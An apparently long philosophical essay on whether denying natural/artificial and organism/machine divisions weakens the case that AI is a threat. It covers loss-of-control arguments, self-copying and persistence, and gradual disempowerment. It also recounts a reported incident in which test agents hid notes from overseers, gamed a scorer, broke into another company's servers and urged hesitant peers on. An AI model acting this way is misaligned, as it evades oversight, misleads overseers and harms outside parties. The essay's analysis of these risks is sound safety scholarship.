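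The computer scientist Josh Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin, who helped to make the first xenobots, attack the division more directly. In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), they go through the familiar contrasts between life and machines one at a time, and argue that people who draw them usually have old machines in mind.

Engineers now use programs that imitate evolution, for example, so not every machine fits the common view that engineers design machines whereas organisms evolve. One such program found the xenobots' shapes, and others have produced jet engines and robots. Some machines are also hard to understand by taking them apart, though people say anyone can understand a machine that way. Studying a single connection in a large neural network reveals very little about how the whole network behaves, and even specialists are surprised that the standard training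 method works as well as it does.

Bongard and Levin would replace the contrast between organisms and machines with several scales. One measures how much effort it takes to change what a system does. Someone has to push a 200-kilogram block of aluminium to move it across a room. A robot of the same weight may need only a signal, and a person can be given a reason to go there next Tuesday. Bongard and Levin expect machines to keep moving towards the low-effort end of this scale.

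Bongard and Levin admit that some differences between organisms and machines remain for now. In a frog, individual cells and organs pursue goals of their own, such as reaching the right shape, and can compensate when something goes wrong elsewhere. Engineers rarely build machines like this. But Bongard and Levin see no deep reason why engineers could not, and they expect such machines to one day suffer from a robotic version of cancer, in which some parts stop serving the whole.

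Their examples refute several bad reasons for separating organisms from machines. Need is not among the contrasts they discuss at length, however, so Jonas's reason still stands. Their new definition of a machine even includes domesticated animals, because breeders have modified them and people use them to get things done. If a cow is a machine because of this, some machines have needs, such as food, and others do not. That difference remains even if the word "machine" no longer marks it.

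Bongard and Levin also point out that laboratories can connect living brain tissue to electronics so closely that the two work as one system. They conclude from these hybrids that nobody can draw a crisp line between a subject and a mere piece of engineering. These borderline cases support the claim that the line is vague, but they do not show that the electronics would need anything once disconnected from the tissue.

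Levin returns to the subject in Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, where he complains that his opponents never specify which machines they mean. A follower of Jonas can answer that they mean any machine, from any era, whose activity does not keep it in existence. By this argument, a machine that had to rebuild itself to last would belong with the organisms.

### Van Dijk and the household robot

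The design researcher Jelle van Dijk supports questioning human superiority but thinks AI is little help in doing so. Posthuman design considers animals, rivers and even objects as well as human users, and some of its supporters describe smart devices as companions with lives of their own. Van Dijk (2020), in *Post-human interaction design, yes, but cautiously*, replies that this applies an old picture of the human being to an appliance. In that picture, which comes from Descartes, an inner mind represents the outside world and then directs the body.

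His example is a small robot whose neural network distinguishes people from cats. The robot follows the Cartesian sequence: the camera turns light into numbers, the network outputs 1 for a person or 2 for a cat, and only then does the robot act. The categories come from the engineers, who trained the network to reproduce judgments that made sense to them. A designer who buys such a network ready-made and then calls the robot a new kind of being has returned to the view of the mind that posthumanists wanted to leave behind.

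Van Dijk thinks the mistake can do harm. A family that regards its robot vacuum cleaner as a member of the household may not notice that it is collecting data about them. He would rather call the vacuum cleaner a sensory extension of the data scientists at the company, much as a hidden camera extends a spy's senses.

The warning about data is sensible, but the point about categories is weaker than van Dijk suggests. A child also learns what a cat is from adults who already know, and we don't say that the adults are judging for her. Many networks trained since then have also learned from huge amounts of text without a fixed list of categories, though people wrote the text. On van Dijk's enactivist view, the child must differ from the robot because she is a living body to which cats can matter, so he still relies on Jonas's argument. The comparison with a spy's camera also works only while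 the device does what the company wants.

### Two senses of autonomy

An enactivist may deny that any existing machine is autonomous, while an engineer calls a car autonomous because it has no driver. They need not disagree, because they use the word differently. The enactivist means that a system has a good of its own. The engineer means operational independence, which is the ability to pursue an objective through changing circumstances without direction, and which comes in degrees.

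In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, contrasted a clock with a target-seeking torpedo. They thought that a clock, however orderly, moves towards no final state, while the torpedo has a goal built into the way it works. The torpedo follows a ship's turns without anyone steering it. But it has no good of its own. If it did, achieving its goal would presumably harm it, because it explodes when it hits the target.

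According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas argued that cybernetics had failed to explain purpose, and that the reality of purpose rests on phenomenology rather than scientific explanation. He may have been right, but the sailors on the ship are in the same danger whether or not he was.

A newborn baby has the opposite combination. Almost everything that happens can be good or bad for her, and she can do little about it except cry.

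AI agents have some operational independence. An agent booking a trip can try another hotel when the first is full without asking the user, and researchers can measure how much such systems can do unaided. Whether they have a good of their own is a separate question, and recent writers who draw on enactivism have approached it mainly by asking what people might owe to AI systems. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, combine Varela's ideas with Haraway's and argue that AI systems have bodies, which include data centres, power grids and chat interfaces. They do not claim that current systems are conscious. They would base moral consideration on the relationships people form with these systems, since nobody can verify what, if anything, goes on inside them.

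But something can have a body in this sense without having needs. A data centre, like a mall, breaks down without maintenance, and technicians replace the failed parts. Pasandi and Pasandi themselves report Parisa Moosavi's argument that machine learning brings AI no closer to having "a good of one's own". That seems right for today's systems, because training changes how well a network performs a task but does not make the network's existence depend on performing it.

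An AI system could act against people even if it had none of the hunger, fear or ambition that often leads people to harm one another. A robot vacuum cleaner does not fear an empty battery, but it returns to its charger because its program requires a charged battery for cleaning the floor. In the same way, a more capable system that did not mind being switched off could still get round a person who was about to interrupt its task, because the interruption would leave the task unfinished.

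If Jonas is right, switching off such a system does it no harm, and Plumwood's complaint about treating others as mere instruments does not apply to it. These conclusions concern what people owe to machines. The harm a machine might do to people depends on its objective, its abilities and whether anyone can stop it, and it can have the abilities to cause harm without needing anything for itself.

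## Does rejecting the divisions show that AI is not a separate threat?

If a machine can harm people without needing anything, the difference between organisms and machines does not make it safe. Some critics of the divisions look for reassurance in the opposite direction and suggest that AI is not separate enough from us to be a threat. The sociologist Vassilis Galanos makes a case of this sort in *Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist* (2018). He says that people who call AI a threat take two things for granted, and that both are mistaken. In outline:

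1. Arguments that AI is a threat assume that it is a separate kind of intelligence, different from natural intelligence.
2. They also assume that intelligence is a property of separable things, such as a person or a robot.
3. The first assumption fails, because the distinction between natural and artificial does not hold up.
4. The second fails, because intelligence belongs to whole systems of people, tools and surroundings.
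5. Therefore the arguments lose their basis.

Galanos stops a little short of the fifth step. He says that AI does not exist as a separate thing, without claiming that it is harmless. He wants people to ask what society does to AI before they ask what AI will do to society, and he hopes this will make them take more responsibility for it. But he does treat the fear of superintelligence as a product of the two assumptions, so the full inference is worth testing.

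He defends the third step with two arguments. The first is that if everything that exists is natural, then AI is natural too. The second is that if everything we perceive is a product of culture, then everything is artificial, and calling something artificial adds no information. Each argument uses a word so broadly that it applies to everything, as Mill's wide sense of "nature" does, and we can't use a word that broad to distinguish dangerous things from safe ones.

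For the fourth step, Galanos draws on Hutchins's work on shared thinking and on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who described a man felling a tree with an axe. Each stroke depends on the cut left by the one before, so Bateson located the mind in the whole circuit of tree, eyes, brain, muscles and axe. Even if he was right, one part of the circuit can still harm another, as when the tree falls on the man.

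Galanos's best evidence comes from newspaper stories about a patrolling robot that bruised a toddler and an algorithm that judged a beauty contest and seemed to discriminate by race. Reporters mainly blamed the machines, although people had built and deployed them. He is right to complain about this, but it shows only that some people blame the wrong party. To judge whether the first two premises are true, we have to look at the arguments that AI is dangerous.

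### Havlík's single process

Havlík uses evolution to reach a similar position. In a paper for the conference volume *Beyond AI* (Romportl, Ircing and colleagues, 2013), he argues that artificiality comes in degrees. His reasons are that breeders have shaped most of the flowers we call natural, and that any artefact consists of ordinary matter that obeys the laws of nature.

Havlík then turns to Darwin, who prepared his readers for natural selection by describing how people breed animals. A breeder steers a process that could have gone the same way without her, so the animals she breeds are not unnatural. Havlík asks why we call selection natural when a predator does the selecting and artificial when a person does.

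The last part of Havlík's argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. John Searle had held that human minds have intentionality of their own, while the intentionality of words and computers derives from ours. Dennett replied that natural selection made the brain, so our intentionality is derived too, and that a robot might pass its intentionality on to things it makes. Havlík infers that intelligence is "one natural process". He adds that, with some exaggeration, we can see ourselves as natural tools for creating the next stage in the history of intelligence.

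Deery does not accept this continuity. In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, he argues that the need to survive shapes the intelligence of every evolved species, and that nothing equivalent has shaped artificial systems. Havlík could answer that developers select among AI systems much as breeders select among dogs. Even if both are cases of selection, they differ because a breeder's puppies also have to stay alive.

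In a later article, *The naturalness of artificial intelligence from the evolutionary perspective* (2018), Havlík asks whether AI is "something unnatural, non-human and therefore dangerous to humanity" or only a continuation of people's natural creativity. This is a false choice, because natural things such as smallpox can be dangerous, and so can products of natural creativity such as gunpowder. His evolutionary account is not very reassuring either, since it treats human beings as tools for producing a later intelligence and so raises the question of what happens to them once that intelligence exists.

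Dennett's account even supports worries about AI. In a note to the later article, Havlík says that Dennett has shown how a mind could be autonomous even if its intentionality came from elsewhere. If so, an AI system could pursue aims that its makers never chose.

### The loss-of-control argument

Many people who worry about advanced AI fear loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a particularly bleak version of this concern in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Summarising it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, that the systems already do things nobody asked for, and that developers have very little ability to make them care about good things. He fears what will happen if developers continue until the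 systems are far more intelligent and still have "weird alien drives".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February, is more cautious. It names three conditions for loss of control: a system must have the abilities to undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must put it where it has the opportunity. The argument also needs a reason why a system would resist people. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take theirs from the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that some things are useful for almost any objective. Put together, the argument runs:

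1. Training can leave an AI system with an objective that nobody intended.
2. A system that pursues almost any objective will do better if it has more resources and nobody interferes with it.
3. AI systems may become able to act for long periods without help, hide what they are doing and evade attempts to stop them.
4. People may give such systems access to important things, such as power grids, bank accounts or large numbers of computers.
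5. Therefore people may lose control of an AI system.

The *International AI Safety Report* gives a simple example of the first premise. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another experiment, feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

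The second premise is more open to question. It applies to a system that persistently pursues an objective and accounts for what might stop it, and critics can doubt whether language models do this reliably enough. The coin agent had the wrong objective but did nothing to stop its developers from correcting it.

None of these premises includes the claim that AI is unnatural, and the first depends on people having trained the system. The third is about what a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the relevant abilities by observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious, so Jonas could accept this premise without changing his view of machines.

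Soares's version does not need a difference in kind, though his word "alien" might suggest that it does. A system with very human drives, such as ambition or greed, could be just as dangerous. *The Selfish Machine* makes this point about life on other planets, which would probably also have evolved by natural selection and might share our selfishness and hunger for power. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems will also evolve by natural selection and acquire such drives. *The Selfish Machine* finds his argument unconvincing, because evolution can be more or less like the kind Darwin described. In this dispute, the side that thinks AI will evolve as animals did is the more worried one.

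Yudkowsky and Soares do not object to alien minds as such, either. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the book's website, they say that their love for friends and neighbours does not feel so different from love for whatever "strange and alien minds" people might build or meet. Soares seems to use "alien drives" to mean drives unlike the ones developers intended.

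Writers on the opposite side also claim, in different words, that developers grow AI rather than craft it. Mind Matters (2025), summarizing the book, explains that we know how a thing works if we have crafted it. Romportl (2014), in *Naturalness of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the difference between artificial and natural lies in what people can grasp with words. He concludes that older AI programs, which engineers wrote as explicit rules, could never produce anything natural, but that AI which emerges from simpler processes can. So he regards a system as natural for much the same reason that Soares regards it as dangerous, and both could be right.

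The argument could still fail if its premises are false. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and self-copying. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the outcome. The evidence on deception was the broadest, but much of it came from artificial set-ups. Two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. Three of the six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

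Experts also read some of the evidence differently. "Situational awareness" is an AI system's ability to use information about itself or its circumstances, such as signs that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* says leading models are starting to show it reliably in some tests. Uuk and colleagues rate it "weakly implausible", partly because a model may have memorised the answers to questions about itself. But their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and they warn that such assessments may lag behind the newest systems.

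### Five senses of "separate"

Galanos's argument is about whether AI is a different kind of thing from us and whether its intelligence belongs to it alone, whereas the loss-of-control argument made by the people he criticises is about what an AI system might do and whether anyone could stop it. "Separate" has at least five senses here, and a system can be separate in some but not others.

| Sense | An AI system is separate if | Earlier arguments against it | Does the loss-of-control argument need it? |
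|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | it arose without people, or outside nature | Havlík's single process; the claim that all human works are natural | No. It assumes that people train the system |
| Kind | its intelligence is wholly unlike ours | Galanos; Haraway; Bongard and Levin's scales | No, though unfamiliar systems may be harder to predict |
| Constitution | it is no part of a person, or of a larger thinking system | The extended mind; Hutchins's navigators; Verbeek's cyborg relation | No |
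| Operation | it can carry on a course of action without human direction or help | None directly, though every AI system still depends on people | Yes, to a sufficient degree |
| Aims | it pursues objectives that people did not intend | Jonas, who denies that machines have aims of their own | Yes, but only in the sense of what its behaviour tends towards |

The earlier arguments are strongest in the first three rows, though some fail even there. For example, a chatbot meets only some of the conditions that make Otto's notebook a plausible part of his mind. Even if all the arguments succeeded, the loss-of-control argument would be unaffected, because it uses only the last two senses.

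The word "separate" has different meanings in the premise and conclusion of the argument "AI is not separate from us, so it cannot be a separate threat." The conclusion follows only if something that shares our origin or is part of us cannot act independently or against us, an assumption we don't make about relatives or business partners.

The most serious challenge is in the last row. According to Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, the philosophers Goddu, Noë and Thompson hold that language models are "tools, not agents", because the tasks they perform are ours. We build the models to serve our interests and values, so it seems wrong to speak of the models' aims.

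But a tool made to serve someone's interests may not do so. In 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that curved round and sank the submarine. A torpedo that followed the submarine's turns would have been even more dangerous, whether or not we called it an agent. The loss-of-control argument assumes only that a system has aims in this limited sense, meaning that it keeps moving towards some result and adjusts when something gets in the way.

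### A tumour, an epidemic and an army

Cancer shows that a part of us can threaten us. A tumour's cells descend from the patient's own cells, carry nearly the same genes and live on her blood, so they are not separate from her in origin, kind or makeup. But they keep dividing when the body's signals would stop healthy cells, and this can kill her.

A tumour is arguably separate from the body in how it operates, because its cells no longer respond to the rest of the body. According to the loss-of-control argument, an AI system might be separate in the same way. The comparison shows only that something can be part of us and still threaten us. It is no reason to think that AI resembles cancer in other ways.

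Rejecting the divisions suggests that a threat can be harder to deal with when it is part of what it threatens. A hospital can stop using a chatbot that one doctor consults more easily than a system that runs its admissions, pharmacy and laboratory. If critics of the divisions are right that people and AI are becoming more closely connected, switching AI off will become more disruptive.

An epidemic depends on people even more than AI does. The influenza virus has no aims and can't copy itself outside living cells, and human influenza spreads from town to town when people travel and meet. An outbreak would largely end if everyone stayed apart for a few weeks, but this almost never happens because no one person can bring it about and many people have good reasons to go out.

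AI is not necessarily safe just because it needs electricity and machines that people maintain. This dependence gives people control only if somebody notices a problem in time and is able and willing to withhold what the system needs. A company whose revenue comes from an AI service may be reluctant to cut the power, and so may the hospitals that use it.

An army consists entirely of human beings whom the state recruits, trains and pays, and it is part of the state. Yet governments have feared their own armies since antiquity. They have to give officers some operational independence, because an army that could act only on instructions from the capital would be useless if communications failed. They then rely on the officers to use that independence for the purposes the government intends. They can stop the soldiers' pay, but armed soldiers may be able to seize the treasury.

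The example of the army also gives the critics some support. Coups sometimes fail because soldiers refuse to fire on people who remind them of their families, so a shared nature can protect people. If Galanos could show that AI systems shared this restraint, his argument would bear on the danger. But he argues that intelligence is spread across people and machines, and a machine could be part of that intelligence without sharing the soldiers' restraint.

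### Measuring operational independence

Researchers can measure part of an AI system's operational independence without deciding whether it is natural or whether it is part of us. Perhaps the best-known figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks that take skilled people anything from seconds to many hours, and estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, called its 50% time horizon. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

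In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It also estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

These figures are less exact than they look. When METR changed its tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR also says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview shows that the model did very well but not how much more it could do. METR does not measure every model, and the newest ones may have no figure.

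A time horizon also measures only part of what the loss-of-control argument depends on. In the tests, a person chooses the task and supplies the computer, and nobody tries to stop the model. Succeeding half the time is not much use to a system that has to avoid discovery at every step. Still, a model that can do two days' work without asking for help clearly needs less direction than one that can do four minutes' work.

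In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. These figures need independent confirmation, because Anthropic makes and sells Claude and used its own models to make the ratings. Humans also supervised the work. If the figures are right, Claude needed much less direction in August than in February, but they do not show that it could have continued if its supervisors had told it to stop.

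For that, researchers would have to study what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls persistence, meaning that a system keeps operating despite attempts to shut it down. The report said in February that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and data to new servers. The report also judged that sustained autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". It came out before METR added Mythos Preview and before OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, so it may understate what systems can do now.

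None of these results depends on where we draw the line between natural and artificial, so the models would complete the same tasks even if everyone accepted Galanos's view.

### A threat from the whole system

Critics of the divisions do better to argue that any loss of control would arise in a system of people and machines than to deny the threat. On this view, attributing the loss to the AI alone misdescribes it, because somebody has to train the model, release it, connect it to a bank account and decide not to check what it does.

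Much of this is already part of the fourth premise of the loss-of-control argument. The *International AI Safety Report* says that the danger depends on how important the connected systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A model that can rent computers and run code has opportunities that the same model lacks as a customer-service chatbot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that people could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

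The weaknesses of current tests also support the critics. Uuk and colleagues found no study whose results they could confidently extend to real use. One reason may be that a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and the people around it, as the critics would expect. If so, testing the model by itself leaves out conditions that affect how it behaves.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) take this approach further in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. On this definition, people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. For example, a faulty system that disrupted food deliveries could leave a city unable to feed itself.

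They also say that control is relative to someone. A company may have full control of a system while its customers have none, so saying that "humanity is losing control of AI" can hide the fact that some people still have a lot of control. Their definition is very broad, however. A drought can also stop a farmer from achieving his goals, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time. Uuk and colleagues study a narrower danger, systems that resist correction, because these are harder to recover from than systems that merely behave unpredictably. Both dangers are worth studying, but evidence that AI can disrupt people's plans does not show that it will resist correction.

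The critics' reply changes what people should do about the threat. Because the danger depends on how a model is deployed as well as on the model itself, people can reduce it not only through better training but also by limiting what a system may do, keeping it out of critical services and making it easier to switch off. They also need to watch for commercial pressure to relax these limits. If a company gives an agent the password to a bank account and the agent empties it, the company should not escape blame by saying that the AI did it.

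However, none of this makes the threat smaller or removes the need to describe what the AI contributes. If an AI agent deletes a company's records, the engineers must find out whether someone gave it the wrong instruction, whether it had permissions it did not need, or whether training gave it an objective nobody wanted. Each fault has a different remedy, and the engineers cannot choose the right one from an account that mentions only "the human–AI system".

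The reply also becomes less useful as the AI system becomes more independent. Suppose a system had copied itself to computers that its developers could neither find nor reach. The developers would still be responsible, and they, their investors and the officials who approved the release would all be part of the history of any disaster that followed. But none of them could stop the system by changing its instructions or withdrawing a permission. Someone would have to deal with the system itself, as firefighters have to deal with a forest fire whoever lit it. People who think the threat comes from the whole system of humans and machines therefore have good reason to act while the humans can still affect what the machines do.

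## Other accounts of where the danger lies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had asked them to. People have since cited the attack to support very different views about what makes AI dangerous, so it is useful for comparing those views.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into software through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Many of those are probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but one that was stuck found a place to leave notes for the others.

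OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spend six days on its premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

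According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. The agents had little need to steal the answers, because within hours they had a way to produce the flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would fail any agent that got its flag in the wrong way. They broke into another company's servers to get round this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make. In his own summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

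All these statements about motives rely on the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. One dispute is over how literally to take that reasoning.

People had made the attack much easier. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough computing time to run for days. For these tests, it had not applied the safeguards it uses in its public products or switched on its system for monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

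OpenAI had also had warnings. An agent left the first known note on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access later that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff made repairs and restarted the tests, but those in charge did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents were leaving notes again. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

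### Agents with aims of their own

Many people see the attack as the work of agents pursuing aims that nobody intended, as the loss-of-control argument predicts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post published before the August reports, explains where such aims might come from. A language model first learns to predict text, which mostly makes it imitate people. Developers then train it to complete tasks such as writing code, rewarding it when it succeeds. The model may learn to pursue success at its current task, to repeat whatever worked before, and to acquire abilities useful for almost any task.

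The post compares this with a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. That AI also does what it was told. On this view, the fact that OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass a test does not excuse them.

Several findings fit this account. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the incident, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved, so the trouble came mostly from agents that could not succeed honestly. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and information that might help the group. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run.

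Other findings fit this account less well. A few agents read the notes and refused to take part, one of them calling the attack "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because it had no permission to harm real systems, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO". An agent with a settled aim would not change its mind so easily. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. If these agents had aims, the aims depended heavily on what other agents told them.

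On this account, the remedy is to change what models try to do. OpenAI says it is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. Some people who hold this view think time may be short. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

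### Vallor's mirror

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that people go wrong as soon as they credit AI systems with minds. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares these systems to mirrors. A language model reflects patterns in what people have written, and its fluent answers are no more thoughts than the body in a mirror is a second body, or even a bad copy of one. It reflects some people much more than others, because some have left far more writing behind.

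Vallor worries most about the people who look into the mirror. If they take the machine for a mind, perhaps one better than their own, they may let it decide for them and lose the practical wisdom that comes from making decisions. Because a model learns from what people have already done, they would also be guided by the past when problems such as climate change may require them to do something new.

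Vallor keeps the distinction between minds and machines but rejects the one between human beings and technology. She draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that people have no ready-made way of life and have to make themselves, partly with tools. This is close to Plessner's natural artificiality. She therefore objects that some technologies help people make themselves badly, not that technology is foreign to them.

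Her account suggests caution about the transcripts. When an agent found the notes, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and others called themselves a swarm. We would expect a model trained on many stories and forum posts about hackers to write like this whether or not it felt any excitement. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, similarly observes that agents can behave in sophisticated ways without feeling loyalty or fearing death, and criticizes people for saying the agents "wanted" to find an answer key.

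But even if the excitement only echoed human writing, the agents still got into the servers, which a reflection could not do. The mirror metaphor fits learning to predict text better than it fits the second stage of training, in which a model can learn a trick that no human ever wrote down.

Vallor's remedy is for people to keep using their own judgment and to build technology that helps them do so. For OpenAI, this might have meant having people who understood the tests well enough to see in May that something was wrong, though it would not have stopped the agents from getting out.

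### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They class AI as a normal technology, along with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it.

This sounds like Galanos's claim that AI does not exist as a separate thing, but the two computer scientists rely mostly on historical evidence, rather than arguing that the line between natural and artificial has collapsed or that the mind extends beyond the skull. For example, factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to find its faults and correct them.

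*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, an unsigned summary of their later work, says that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not while companies develop it. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this claim, because the main model was still being tested and OpenAI never meant to release it. They could answer that anyone who runs an agent on computers connected to other people's has in effect deployed it. That seems reasonable, but it means a laboratory test may need as many precautions as a product.

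In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor described two views of the attack in Normal Tech's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. AI safety researchers mainly see a failure of alignment, or getting a system to do what its developers intend. Security specialists see a company that neglected basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor think each camp is partly right. They say that known methods would have prevented this attack, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. They want more research on control, tools that make the results easy to use, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They also want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

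Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is more critical of talk of alignment. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that very basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" the attack. She thinks OpenAI benefits when people believe its models have intentions, because this belief excuses the company and makes its products look powerful.

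In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about the official inquiries, including those by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warn that investigators who focus on how the models behaved and neglect what managers decided may end up building the company's defence for it. The choice of words affects what evidence investigators ask for. An inquiry into a rogue agent would begin with the transcripts, but an inquiry into a company would also cover who restarted the tests in July and what they had been told.

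All this could be true even if the agents acted without direction. As with Latour's man and his gun, what caused the harm is a separate question from who is accountable for it, so a court could hold OpenAI liable without deciding whether the agents had aims.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that institutions will keep AI under control. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues fear that AI will change the institutions themselves. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue roughly as follows:

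1. People influence economies, governments and cultures partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping.
2. They also have influence because institutions need them. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As AI systems become better and cheaper than people at this work, institutions will need people less.
4. Institutions will then have less reason to serve human interests, and people will have less power to make them.
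5. Therefore people may lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever seizes power.

The second premise explains why even a selfish ruler may pay for schools and hospitals. Something like the fourth step already happens in some countries that rely on oil revenue, where the government can more easily ignore its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also think that losses in one area make losses in others more likely. For example, a company that has replaced most of its staff can spend the savings on lobbying for laws that favour automation.

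The third premise depends on competition. A manager who would rather keep her human staff may have to replace them if her rivals replace theirs, even if nobody in the industry wants the final result. But the fourth step does not necessarily follow. Many societies look after people whose labour they do not need, such as the very old, and voters could insist on keeping such arrangements while they still had the power to.

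Kulveit and colleagues, like the critics who say that danger comes from the whole system of people and machines, do not locate it in a single AI. But they draw their reasons from economics and political science, and their argument that AI systems could disempower people by replacing them depends on a distinction between humans and AI.

By their account, the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is a more typical example of the danger than the attack itself, which was sudden and which people noticed. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. Three people could not read them all in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using computing time worth about $400,000. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

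The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They had to rely substantially on its judgment and could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI also plans to give machines more of the oversight work. It wants monitoring systems that can eventually shut down severe problems without waiting for a person.

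People were still in charge of this investigation. They chose the questions, checked what they could and published their doubts. Hospitals also rely on machines for blood tests that no doctor could do by eye, but they can compare a machine's results with a second method. The investigators had no check as good. If overseers were never in a position to reject the machines' results, they would keep their posts but have little influence.

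Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence in important institutions, and strengthening people's ability to affect those institutions. More secure tests would do nothing to stop people losing influence. Obedient agents might even make the problem worse, because companies would be quicker to replace people with them.

### Enframing

Heidegger looked for the danger in how people understand the world. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he contrasts an old wooden bridge over the Rhine with a hydroelectric power station. The bridge joins the two banks and leaves the river as it was, whereas the power station makes the river appear as a supply of water pressure. Even the beautiful river that tourists come to see has become something that the holiday industry keeps in stock. He called this understanding enframing. His argument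 is approximately this:

1. People usually think of technology as a set of means that they use for their own ends.
2. Before they can choose any means, things must already appear to them in some way, for instance as a source of power.
3. In the modern age, everything increasingly appears as a resource to order, store and use.
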